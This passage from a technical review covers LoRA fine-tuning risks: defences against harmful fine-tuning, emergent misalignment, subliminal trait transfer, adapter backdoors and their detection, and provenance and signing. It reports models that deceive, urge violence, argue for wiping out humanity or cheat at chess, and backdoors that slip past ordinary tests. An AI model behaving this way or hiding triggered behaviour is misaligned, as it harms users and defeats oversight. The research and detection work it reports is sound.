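| SafeLoRA | 8.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| AsFT | 9.0% | 65.0% | 70.5% |
| Constrained SFT | 7.5% | about 42% | 45.5% |
| PACT | 6.0% | 9.0% | 13.5% |

When the fine-tuning data is harmless, the model is just as safe without SafeLoRA as with it. SafeLoRA has no damage to prevent in that case, so the first column is almost no evidence of whether it works. Its protection appears to collapse once the data includes 250 harmful examples.

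The collapse isn't universal either. On Llama-3.1-8B, trained on mathematics with 10% harmful data, SafeLoRA kept the attack success rate at 9.0%, compared with 87.0% for undefended training. AsFT did worse than no defence on that model, at 95.0%, but better than SafeLoRA on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. PACT was the most consistent, as one might expect in tests run by its own developers, but its attack success rate was still 29.5% on Qwen trained on mathematics with harmful data.

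So a defence that works on one model with harmless data may do nothing on another, or after a few harmful examples get into the dataset. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in their tests that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another, and that the defences' success depended on the model. An organisation that uses SafeLoRA or PACT still needs to screen its data for harmful examples.

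### Open weights that resist harmful fine-tuning

Everything so far assumes that the person fine-tuning the model wants to keep it safe. Someone who wants a harmful model will leave the defences out. With a hosted service, the provider can still screen the data and apply a defence itself. With open weights, any protection has to be in the weights before release and survive any later training.

Tamper-resistant training (TAR) is the best-known attempt to make safety training survive fine-tuning. The developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that they fail. But a real attacker can choose different data, a different learning rate or a longer run, and needs only one combination that works.

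Seth and colleagues tested TAR and six other training-stage methods on harmless data and found that they barely beat undefended fine-tuning and did not carry over between model families, with refusal rates of 22% or less. The test of TAR is imperfect because the library applies it during the customer's fine-tuning, whereas its designers meant developers to use it before release. Still, methods that struggle with harmless data, which should be the easier case, are poor candidates for stopping a determined attacker.

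Unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, has a similar weakness. Seth and colleagues cite work in which light fine-tuning brought back the supposedly unlearned behaviour, so the training had probably hidden the knowledge without erasing it. They also cite research on how hard it is to certify that such safeguards will last, because a safeguard that survives known attacks may still fail against a new one.

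Developers can leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so that an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge as well as remove the refusals. This can't protect against harms that need no special knowledge, such as harassment or fraud. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume that someone can train away the model's refusals to help with those harms.

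## Unintended traits and hidden behaviours carried by adapters

Some people fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, but fine-tuning can also give it harmful habits or odd preferences that nobody intended and that appear nowhere in the training data. These changes often show up in answers to harmless questions, so refusal tests can miss them.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples. Betley and others discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as proposing violence as a way to make money quickly and arguing for wiping out humanity.

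Betley and others also trained control models, one on secure code and another on insecure code presented as educational. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither became broadly misaligned. The educational control is more informative because it shows that insecure code alone doesn't cause broad misalignment. A plausible explanation is that training on code that secretly endangers its user teaches the model to write like someone who wishes the user harm.

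To measure the effect, Betley and others asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give the original rates as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They got 6.6% when they repeated the Qwen experiment. At a rate of 4.7%, someone who asked each of the eight questions once would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

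### What rank-1 adapters revealed

Turner and others (2025) produced the effect without code, by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough.

A rank-1 update changes a matrix's output along only one direction, which makes its effect easier to trace. Soligo and others (2025) computed a misalignment direction from the activations of a rank-1 fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B, much as others have computed the refusal direction. Adding this direction made the original model misaligned, and removing it reduced misalignment in that fine-tune and two others. Researchers at OpenAI found a related "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o that existed before the fine-tuning.

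Drake and Eberstadt copied a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5-32B model into another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, against about 1.1% with random directions. When they removed the direction from a model trained on openly harmful advice, its rate of misaligned answers roughly halved, from 21% to 10%. The direction therefore causes some of the misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that attention heads at the same three locations contributed to misalignment in three separately trained adapters for Qwen2.5-3B, and that the heads' activations were partly interchangeable between adapters.

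These results suggest that the adapter strengthens a pattern the base model already contains, which would explain why rank 1 is enough. The 13-parameter adapter that improved Qwen's mathematics presumably worked for a similar reason.

LoRA may produce broad misalignment more readily than full fine-tuning does. When trained on insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt's Qwen2.5-32B model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with a rank-32 adapter and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. They suggest that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the flawed code without the broader misalignment. The two methods also used different learning rates, which could explain part of the gap. Full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent misalignment, since it led to misaligned answers about 20% of the time when the data was bad medical advice.

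### A benchmark with eight kinds of misalignment

A single misalignment rate can't show how a model has changed, so Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours with 3,202 test items. They trained 104 rank-32 adapters, one for each combination of eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with harmless answers. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data, because a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on it has only learned its task.

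They report each change as a share of the worst change possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50% of answers before training and 70% afterwards, the shift is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer now shows the behaviour. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, and its last column shows the change in ability on three ordinary benchmarks.

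| Base model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy | Ability, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | 0.223 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | 0.116 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
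| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | 0.173 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

The controls showed almost no shift, so the change was caused by the harmful content of the answers rather than by fine-tuning itself. Larger models were not consistently safer. Ministral's score is harder to interpret than the others because the model also became less capable, and some of its bad answers may be mistakes.

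Qwen3.8-27B's misalignment rate barely changed, rising from 13.5% to 13.7%, although its adapters had trained normally. Domingues and colleagues point out that this model has an unusual design, with ordinary attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, so LoRA could modify less of it. The result may reflect the adapters' limited reach more than the model's resistance to misalignment.

The original eight questions missed some of these changes. Adapters trained on insecure code averaged zero on them across the eight models, while discrimination rose by 0.18. In 68% of pairs of adapters with the same score, at least one behaviour, most often deception, differed by more than 0.20. A refusal test would have done even worse, because average refusal rates changed by at most 6.3 percentage points for any model, including Ministral.

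Each figure comes from one training run, and the effect can depend on trivial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and further training on the risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team equalised the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the risky advice could misalign the model again. A sudden turn in the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, appeared only in the first phase of training, so it isn't a dependable warning sign.

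### Defences during training

Inoculation was the most successful defence in Drake and Eberstadt's tests. The developer adds an instruction asking for the flawed behaviour to the training prompts, and leaves it out when the model is in use. Because the instruction explains the flaw, the model can learn the examples without changing how it behaves elsewhere. On insecure code, inoculation cut the misalignment rate from 4.75% to 0.0%. Another method removes selected directions from the activations during training. In earlier work, it reduced misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in a Mistral model.

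Pushing a model away from the misalignment direction during training can make it more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from about 19% to 28%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it rose from about 24% to 50%. Using random directions instead caused no such increase. They attribute the result to the model having many ways to learn openly harmful advice, so that it can still learn it when one is blocked.

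A simpler precaution is to penalise the model during fine-tuning for moving far from the original. Domingues and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that such penalties reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it. They also cite work in which common interventions only hid the problem, so that models passed the standard questions but still misbehaved in particular contexts. The 0.0% for inoculation comes from the standard eight questions, so it doesn't rule out hidden misbehaviour of this kind.

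### Subliminal learning

A careful reviewer could find insecure code or bad medical advice in a dataset. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and others described the effect in 2025, using an experiment with four steps:

1. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it that it loved owls.
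2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers, and they discarded any output that contained anything else.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the numbers without the system prompt.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal and compared it with a control student, trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

The student named owls more often than the control did. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with rank-8 adapters and 10,000 number sequences per teacher. In its most striking case, the teacher preferred Donald Trump, and the Qwen2.5-7B student mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control.

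They also trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a statistical filter of that kind would have let the data through.

Subliminal learning was weaker in Gemma-3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. Resistance to subliminal learning doesn't seem to imply resistance to emergent misalignment, since a newer Ministral model was the most susceptible in EMERGE.

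More complicated traits can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none with a man's name. In chess games that a model could win only by cheating, students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat 58.3% of the time, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which an ordinary dataset doesn't include. But training a student only on the text of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions still raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

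### Why numbers can carry a preference

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains subliminal learning through steering. A system prompt about owls acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. The student can predict those numbers better by learning a similar vector, which also makes it favour owls. This account fits the finding that preferences steering could not induce, such as those for giraffes and frogs, did not transfer. It also fits the finding that a vector taken from one model was more useful for predicting that model's numbers than another model's.

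It is less clear what in the numbers carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. By contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced every number with a random draw that kept only the teacher's overall frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

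A student model may also pick up the subject of its teacher's attitude without the attitude itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher that expressed hatred of cats. These students named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that expressed love for cats and 8% for the original model.

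### The dispute over LoRA

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that trait transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One rank-32 student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when there was no system prompt. An organisation that tests an adapter under a different system prompt from the one its customers get could therefore miss the trait.

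*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the earlier claim about rank rested on a pattern caused by using one learning rate for every rank. When each rank used its best learning rate, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of answers, while a fully fine-tuned student did so in 3%. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning and every rank tested transferred the trait strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect as adding new examples.

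Feng and colleagues also found that penalties which keep the weights close to the original model strengthen subliminal learning. They suggest that a penalty favours simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising them. Similar penalties are among the defences against emergent misalignment, so those defences could make subliminal learning worse.

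A student model is much more likely to pick up a teacher's preference when the two share a base model, but this isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues compared many pairs of small models and counted the runs in which a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the probability of the student naming that animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs and training data, it happened in 14% of runs, with a median rise of 2.5 points. These models had at most about a billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for larger ones.

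### Why the source of synthetic data belongs in a model's provenance

Suppose the insurer has too few real claims letters and asks a language model to write 10,000 more. A reviewer reads them and finds nothing wrong. The letters could still carry a hidden trait, depending on which model wrote them and whether that model is related to the insurer's base model. The reviewer can't determine either from the letters.

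The insurer would need to keep the exact version of the generating model, not just its name, along with any adapter attached to it and the full instructions it received. In the owl experiment, the trait came entirely from the system prompt. The teacher had the developer's original weights, so its hash would have matched. The insurer should also keep the letters, because the same data can be harmless in one training run and pass on a trait in another. For example, a dataset that was safe for full fine-tuning might not be safe for training a rank-1 adapter.

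### Adapters from other people

An organisation that downloads an adapter seldom has any of this information. The adapter can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under certain inputs. Ding reported in March 2026 that adapters which seem safe separately can be unsafe together, so testing each one alone is not enough. People can also deliberately remove a model's safety training at low cost. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has done this. Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (2025) that screening the training data at a hosted service is not sufficient protection either.

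### What the weights reveal without running the adapted model

An algorithm can sometimes identify an adapter's purpose from its weights, even though a person inspecting them can't. Nief and colleagues found that, at ranks below 64, the strongest singular direction of the update was enough to reproduce most of the subliminal effect. A trait concentrated in so few directions should be easier to find.

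Amjith and colleagues built a "weight lens" that searches for such a trait. For each candidate word w, they run the base model on short phrases ending in that word, and compute a direction τ that distinguishes it from the other candidates. They then score the word by how strongly the adapter can write along that direction:

s(w) = Σₘ ‖τᵀΔWₘ‖²

Here ΔWₘ is the adapter's update to matrix m, and the sum covers the matrices that write into the model's main stream of activations. For example, if a 2 by 2 update has rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), a word with direction (1, 0) picks out the first row and scores 3² + 4² = 25, while a word with direction (0, 1) picks out the second row and scores 0.

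Amjith and colleagues tested the lens on 30 student models whose teachers favoured a particular animal or colour. Among 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the correct one first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. Several of the misses were close, such as "kitten" for cat. Asking the students about the trait worked less well. When the researchers ranked 30 possible answers by how much training had raised their probability, the correct answer came first for at most 7 of the 30 students, compared with 25 for the lens. Comparing each student's answers with those of the other students, instead of with the original model's, raised the 7 to 17.

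The lens ranks some word first for every adapter, even a harmless one, so they also tested whether it could distinguish the 54 students with a trait from the ten without one. It did so with an AUC of 1.000 on the English words and 0.998 on the shorter lists. At a threshold that caught 90% of the affected students, it flagged none of the unaffected ones. With only ten unaffected students, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

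The traits were also simple enough to name in a word or short phrase, and nearly all the adapters came from one base model. An auditor using the lens has to guess which words to look for, and a tendency to deceive may have no single word that stands for it.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a method for detecting backdoors in adapters. The method calculates statistics from the singular values of an adapter's attention updates and compares them with those of 400 harmless adapters for the same base model. The study used 100 adapters with backdoors for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and reports that the method cleanly separated them from the harmless ones. This is encouraging for sites that host adapters, because the method needs neither the training data nor the hidden condition that triggers the backdoor.

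Even a small error rate produces many false alarms at that scale. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of harmless adapters, it would raise around 500 false alarms in a collection of 50,000, which is about as many adapters as Taraghi and colleagues examined. If only ten of the adapters had a backdoor and the scanner caught them all, about 98% of its warnings would be wrong.

All these methods work best on a separate adapter file. After a merge, an auditor must know the base model and subtract its exact weights to recover the update, and even then rounding may have removed part of it.

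### What needs test inputs

Weight-only detectors need a baseline of normal adapters for each base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* compared a weight-only detector with a behavioural detector, which runs the adapted model on test inputs. The behavioural detector worked on other model sizes, families and adapter ranks without retuning, while the weight-only detector was specific to the base model used to calibrate it. An organisation that receives adapters for many base models may therefore do better with behavioural tests, though they take more computation.

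Running the model is also the only way to learn how often a bad behaviour occurs. To test for emergent misalignment, the tester should ask harmless open-ended questions many times, as well as make harmful requests. Rao and colleagues found that models that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions showed no strong signal on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. Ordinary tests are less likely to detect a backdoor, because they may never include the input that activates it.

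Security companies have begun to publish their own detectors. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage check for adapters before deployment. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents scanning as a way to reduce the risk and acknowledges that no complex system can guarantee the removal of every risk. Both are company research, and both companies sell security products, so a buyer should ask for false-alarm and miss rates on adapters that the detectors' developers did not make.

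Finding a backdoor doesn't make it possible to switch it off. Harabor and colleagues tried to suppress backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering their activations. A direction from a published backdoor-detection method worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the hidden condition worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the condition. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage steering does to written answers. If the suspect adapter is still a separate file, the operator can stop loading it.

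## What is recorded about adapted models, and what a full record contains

An operator can stop loading a suspect adapter only if it knows which of its models use that adapter. Whether it knows depends on what people recorded when they trained, merged and shared those models, and on public sites they often record very little.

### Parent links and model cards

On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, uploaders can add a tag giving a model's parent and how they derived the model from it (fine-tuning, adapter training, quantisation or merging). Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw family trees for the site's 1.86 million models. Some trees were nearly 40 generations deep. The trees include only the parents that uploaders declared, so a fine-tuned model without the tag appears to have no ancestors unless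 someone infers them another way.

About 67% of the models had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model's uses, performance and risks. The median card was 2,073 characters long, or about 238 words. Models with a declared parent or child almost always had a card, even if it was only a few characters long, so most of the models without a card had no declared parent or child. On average, a parent's card was about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

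A training script copies the rank and learning rate into the record more reliably than a person does, but a person has to add who approved the model and whether the trainer had the right to use the data.

More recent counts also show large gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left empty more than half of the fields for the licence and the method of derivation. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a program that extracted model names from each card's text found the correct base model in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. Someone with only the card's text would often not learn which model they were adapting.

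Training software strongly influences which details of an adapter's training are recorded. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting site. The base model's family was available for 98% of them, but detailed training information was available for fewer than a quarter. One training tool produced 45% of the adapters, and it saves only the base model, the number of steps or epochs, and a single trigger word. Changing the defaults of a few such tools would probably improve records more than asking thousands of hobbyists to write longer model cards.

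### What people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) weighted models by downloads because most uploaded models have few users. Hired annotators researched 2,875 popular models, which made up about half of all Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Models derived by supervised fine-tuning received 21% of downloads, those derived by continued pretraining 16%, and quantised models 4%. About 7% of downloads went to models that had gone through several rounds of adaptation. The share for parameter-efficient fine-tuning rose from 6.5% in 2024 to 8.8% in 2025.

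Download counts are only a rough proxy for use, and they exclude adapters that companies train and keep private. They do show how often users get a model from a third party rather than from its developer. Over the most recent year, three organisations that mainly convert and compress other people's models accounted for more than 22% of downloads. The original developers never published hashes for those files.

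The share of downloads going to models whose training data was both named and public also fell, from 79.3% up to 2022 to 39.8% in 2025. The annotators judged an adapted model only on the data used to adapt it, so a fine-tuned model could meet this standard even if only the base model's developer knew what data the base model was trained on. The annotators also read papers and code repositories, which a company's software can't do. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models have their training datasets listed in machine-readable form.

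### Licences that change between parent and child

Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-child pairs of models and found that they differed in 15%. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. When children of Gemma models had a different licence, it was usually Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has these terms. Some children of models under a non-commercial licence had the MIT licence, which allows anyone to sell copies.

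Uploaders who change a model's licence label are probably often offering rights they don't have, and a company that relies on the new label could build a product on a model it isn't allowed to sell. The change alone doesn't prove a breach, because the uploader may have separate permission.

Jewitt and colleagues followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive licences were kept through to the application 95.1% of the time, while each category of licence that imposes obligations was kept less than 7% of the time. One popular model labelled Apache 2.0 has 21 listed training datasets, of which nine have no licence and three require derived works to keep the same terms. The study compares only licence labels and does not settle whether a dataset's terms legally bind a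 model trained on it.

Large developers also often omit the licence text or copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 models and datasets that 15 major organisations had labelled as permissive, and found that only seven included both. An organisation that adapts a model should therefore save the full licence terms on the day it downloads the model, along with the terms of any parent models.

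### Identifying the base model and the adapter

A full record starts with the exact version of the base model, its source and a hash of every file. These files include the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template, because a change to any of them can alter the model's answers.

These entries prevent someone from attaching an adapter to the wrong base. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which then scored 61.5% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. When they added a fifth adapter whose declared base was Llama 3, the score fell to 38.1%. The adapter loaded without an error because Llama 3 and 3.1 have matrices of the same shape. The fifth adapter also changed the weights much more than the others did, so the mismatch may not explain the whole drop.

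On ten short prompts, the fifth adapter changed the model's predictions about as much as the sound adapters did, so a quick test would not have revealed the problem. The only sign of it was the adapter's declared base model.

Aharon and colleagues also took 80 adapters from search results for two base models and found that six (7.5%) passed their checks. Most of those that failed were made for a different version of the model and may work well with that version. Choosing an adapter from a search page by its title is therefore risky.

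For the adapter itself, the record needs the hashes of the weight and configuration files, the method, the rank, α, the scaling rule, the list of modified matrices and any unusual initialisation. Reviewers can use the configuration hash to detect edits made after approval, but they need the written values to notice a setting that was wrong from the start, such as rank-stabilised scaling being on when it should have been off.

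The total size of the update is also worth recording. For a LoRA adapter it is

√(Σ ‖(α/r)BA‖²)

where the sum covers all the modified matrices and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. The four adapters that Aharon and colleagues accepted had sizes between 1.07 and 16.62. One public "code" adapter had a size of 0.02, and the model gave the same answers with or without it. Without this check, an organisation could test and approve an adapter that does nothing.

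### Merging and quantisation

The record should list each merge and quantisation in order, with the software version, the number format, the strength applied to each adapter and the hash of the result. In their main experiment, Aharon and colleagues added four adapters to the base model at full strength, and its GSM8K score fell from 70.7% to 60.3%. At half strength, the score was 70.5%. A note that names the adapters but omits their strengths would fit both models.

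The organisation should also keep the original adapter and its own copy of the base model, since someone else's download page can disappear.

### Training data

For each data source, the record needs to include a fixed version or hash, the origin, the licence or other right to use it, and how it was filtered. If a rights holder complains two years later, the organisation can find out which of its models were trained on that source. Without the record, it might have to treat every model it trained in that period as affected.

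If the training set contained personal data, the record should also state what kinds, the legal ground for using it and how staff removed names or other identifying details. A separate, restricted index should link each person to the training examples about them. Without one, an organisation that receives a deletion request can't tell which adapters were trained on that person's information. Keeping the index out of the main record lets auditors and customers read the record without seeing the names.

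If a model wrote some of the examples, the record should identify that model and any adapter and instructions it used, because of the risk of subliminal learning.

An empty field is ambiguous, since the developer may have used no data of that kind, forgotten to list it or decided to keep it secret. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes a format that removes some of this ambiguity. Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project, lets a developer list each training dataset by a permanent identifier, with its number of tokens and its share of the total, and mark the list as complete, partial or undisclosed. The project does not check whether the list is accurate.

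### Settings and test results

Adapters with identical configuration files can behave very differently, as Xie and Alanwar's rank-256 adapters for Mistral did when only the learning rate changed. The record should therefore include the version of the training code and its libraries, the hardware, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps and the random seed. Another engineer can then repeat the run closely enough to check it. The new adapter file may still have a different hash from the original, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time and the rounding errors build up.

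Test results should cover the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant gave biased answers, but the original model already gave many of them. Without the original model's results, fine-tuning would appear to have caused them all. Both sets of results should use the same questions, system prompt, temperature and judge, and each result should include the hash of the file that produced it. If the organisation also saves the answers, it can rescore them when a better judge becomes available.

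### Use, approval and expiry

The last entries cover the model's use and approval. A statement of the intended and untested uses stops another department from putting a letter-writing model in a public chatbot. A named approver, ideally with the authority to withdraw the model, gives staff someone to call when it misbehaves. An expiry date forces a review even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. The approval should also lapse if anyone changes the files, the system prompt or the use.

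### A clinic's record

Suppose a clinic wants a model that turns doctors' notes into letters for patients. The clinic, the model and all the figures below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Heron-8B-Instruct, version 2.1, from the developer's page on 3 September 2026; hashes of all nine files; copy of the licence |
| Adapter | LoRA, rank 16, α 32, standard scaling; two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers; 8,388,608 parameters; size 2.4; hash 7be1… |
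| Released file | Adapter merged at full strength, then quantised to 8 bits; hash c04d…; base and adapter in the archive |
| Real data | 6,000 letters by the clinic's doctors, 2021 to 2025, without names, addresses or dates of birth; patient index held by the data protection officer |
| Generated data | 1,200 letters from Heron-8B-Instruct, version 2.1, with no adapter; full instructions in the archive |
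| Training | Code version 18f2…; one 80-gigabyte GPU; learning rate 0.0001; batches of 16; three epochs (1,350 steps); seed 7 |
| Intended use | Drafts for a doctor to check; no direct use by patients and no treatment decisions |
| Approval | Medical director, 1 December 2026 |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or on any change to the files, system prompt or use |

The test results have three columns because the clinic tested the adapter at run time before merging and quantising it.

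| Test | Base model | Adapter at run time | Released file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 letters: no serious error | 71% | 94% | 91% |
| 500 harmful requests: refused | 88% | 79% | 80% |
| 250 harmless medical questions: refused | 6% | 4% | 4% |

The third column has 12 more letters with a serious error than the second. If the clinic had tested only the run-time version, it would have approved the model based on a figure that didn't apply to the file its doctors use.

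The released file's refusal rate is eight percentage points below the base model's. A different random seed can produce a gap of that size, so a single run can't show that the letters caused the drop. The cause hardly matters for the approval, because this file refuses 80% of harmful requests either way. The medical director accepts that rate for a tool that only doctors use. If reception staff later want a chatbot for patients, the record shows that the approval doesn't cover one.

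In March a patient asks the clinic to delete her data. The index shows that three of the 6,000 letters were about her, and the record shows which released file was trained on them. The law determines what the clinic must do next, but the clinic at least knows which model the request concerns. In April the developer of Heron reports a fault in version 2.1, and the clinic searches its records for that version's hashes and finds this adapter and two others. The records also show that the faulty version generated 1,200 of the training letters, so attaching the adapter to a corrected base model might not remove the problem.

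The training script can record the hashes, settings and sizes, so the clinic's staff only have to supply the data rights, intended use and approval, which they need to decide anyway.

### Signing the files and the record

Someone could still replace the released file or edit the refusal rate in the record. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The signer uses a private key to compute a code from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the data and that it hasn't changed since.

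The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a specification for signing models of any format and size. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains the procedure. The signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest. The developer then signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole folder. The developer can sign with an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate, or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an online identity such as an email account.

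Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing library with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, though the page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still lists the software as alpha. NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Most adapters in the surveys above come from individuals, who have less reason to sign them.

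The clinic should put the record in the same folder as the adapter and the released file before signing. If it signs only the model files, anyone can swap the record for a more flattering one without invalidating the signature. The manifest can also hold information such as the model version and dataset details. When OpenSSF (2025) launched the specification, it planned a common format for such information, including training data and compliance.

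### Inventories in SPDX and CycloneDX

A signed folder is hard to search when a company has 500 models. For ordinary software, companies keep a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI models.

The Linux Foundation's SPDX has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets since version 3.0, released in 2024. CycloneDX, from the software security non-profit OWASP, is also an international standard, Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), whose current second edition corresponds to CycloneDX 1.7. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon*, the next major version was due in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML BOM* (2026) covers using the format for AI models.

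CycloneDX has fields for file hashes, licences and a model card, as HexDocs' *API Reference* for one CycloneDX library shows. The clinic would enter the base model, the adapter and the released file as separate components, each with its own hash, and link the released file to the other two. The approver and expiry date may need custom fields. The clinic could then find every model built on Heron 2.1 with one query.

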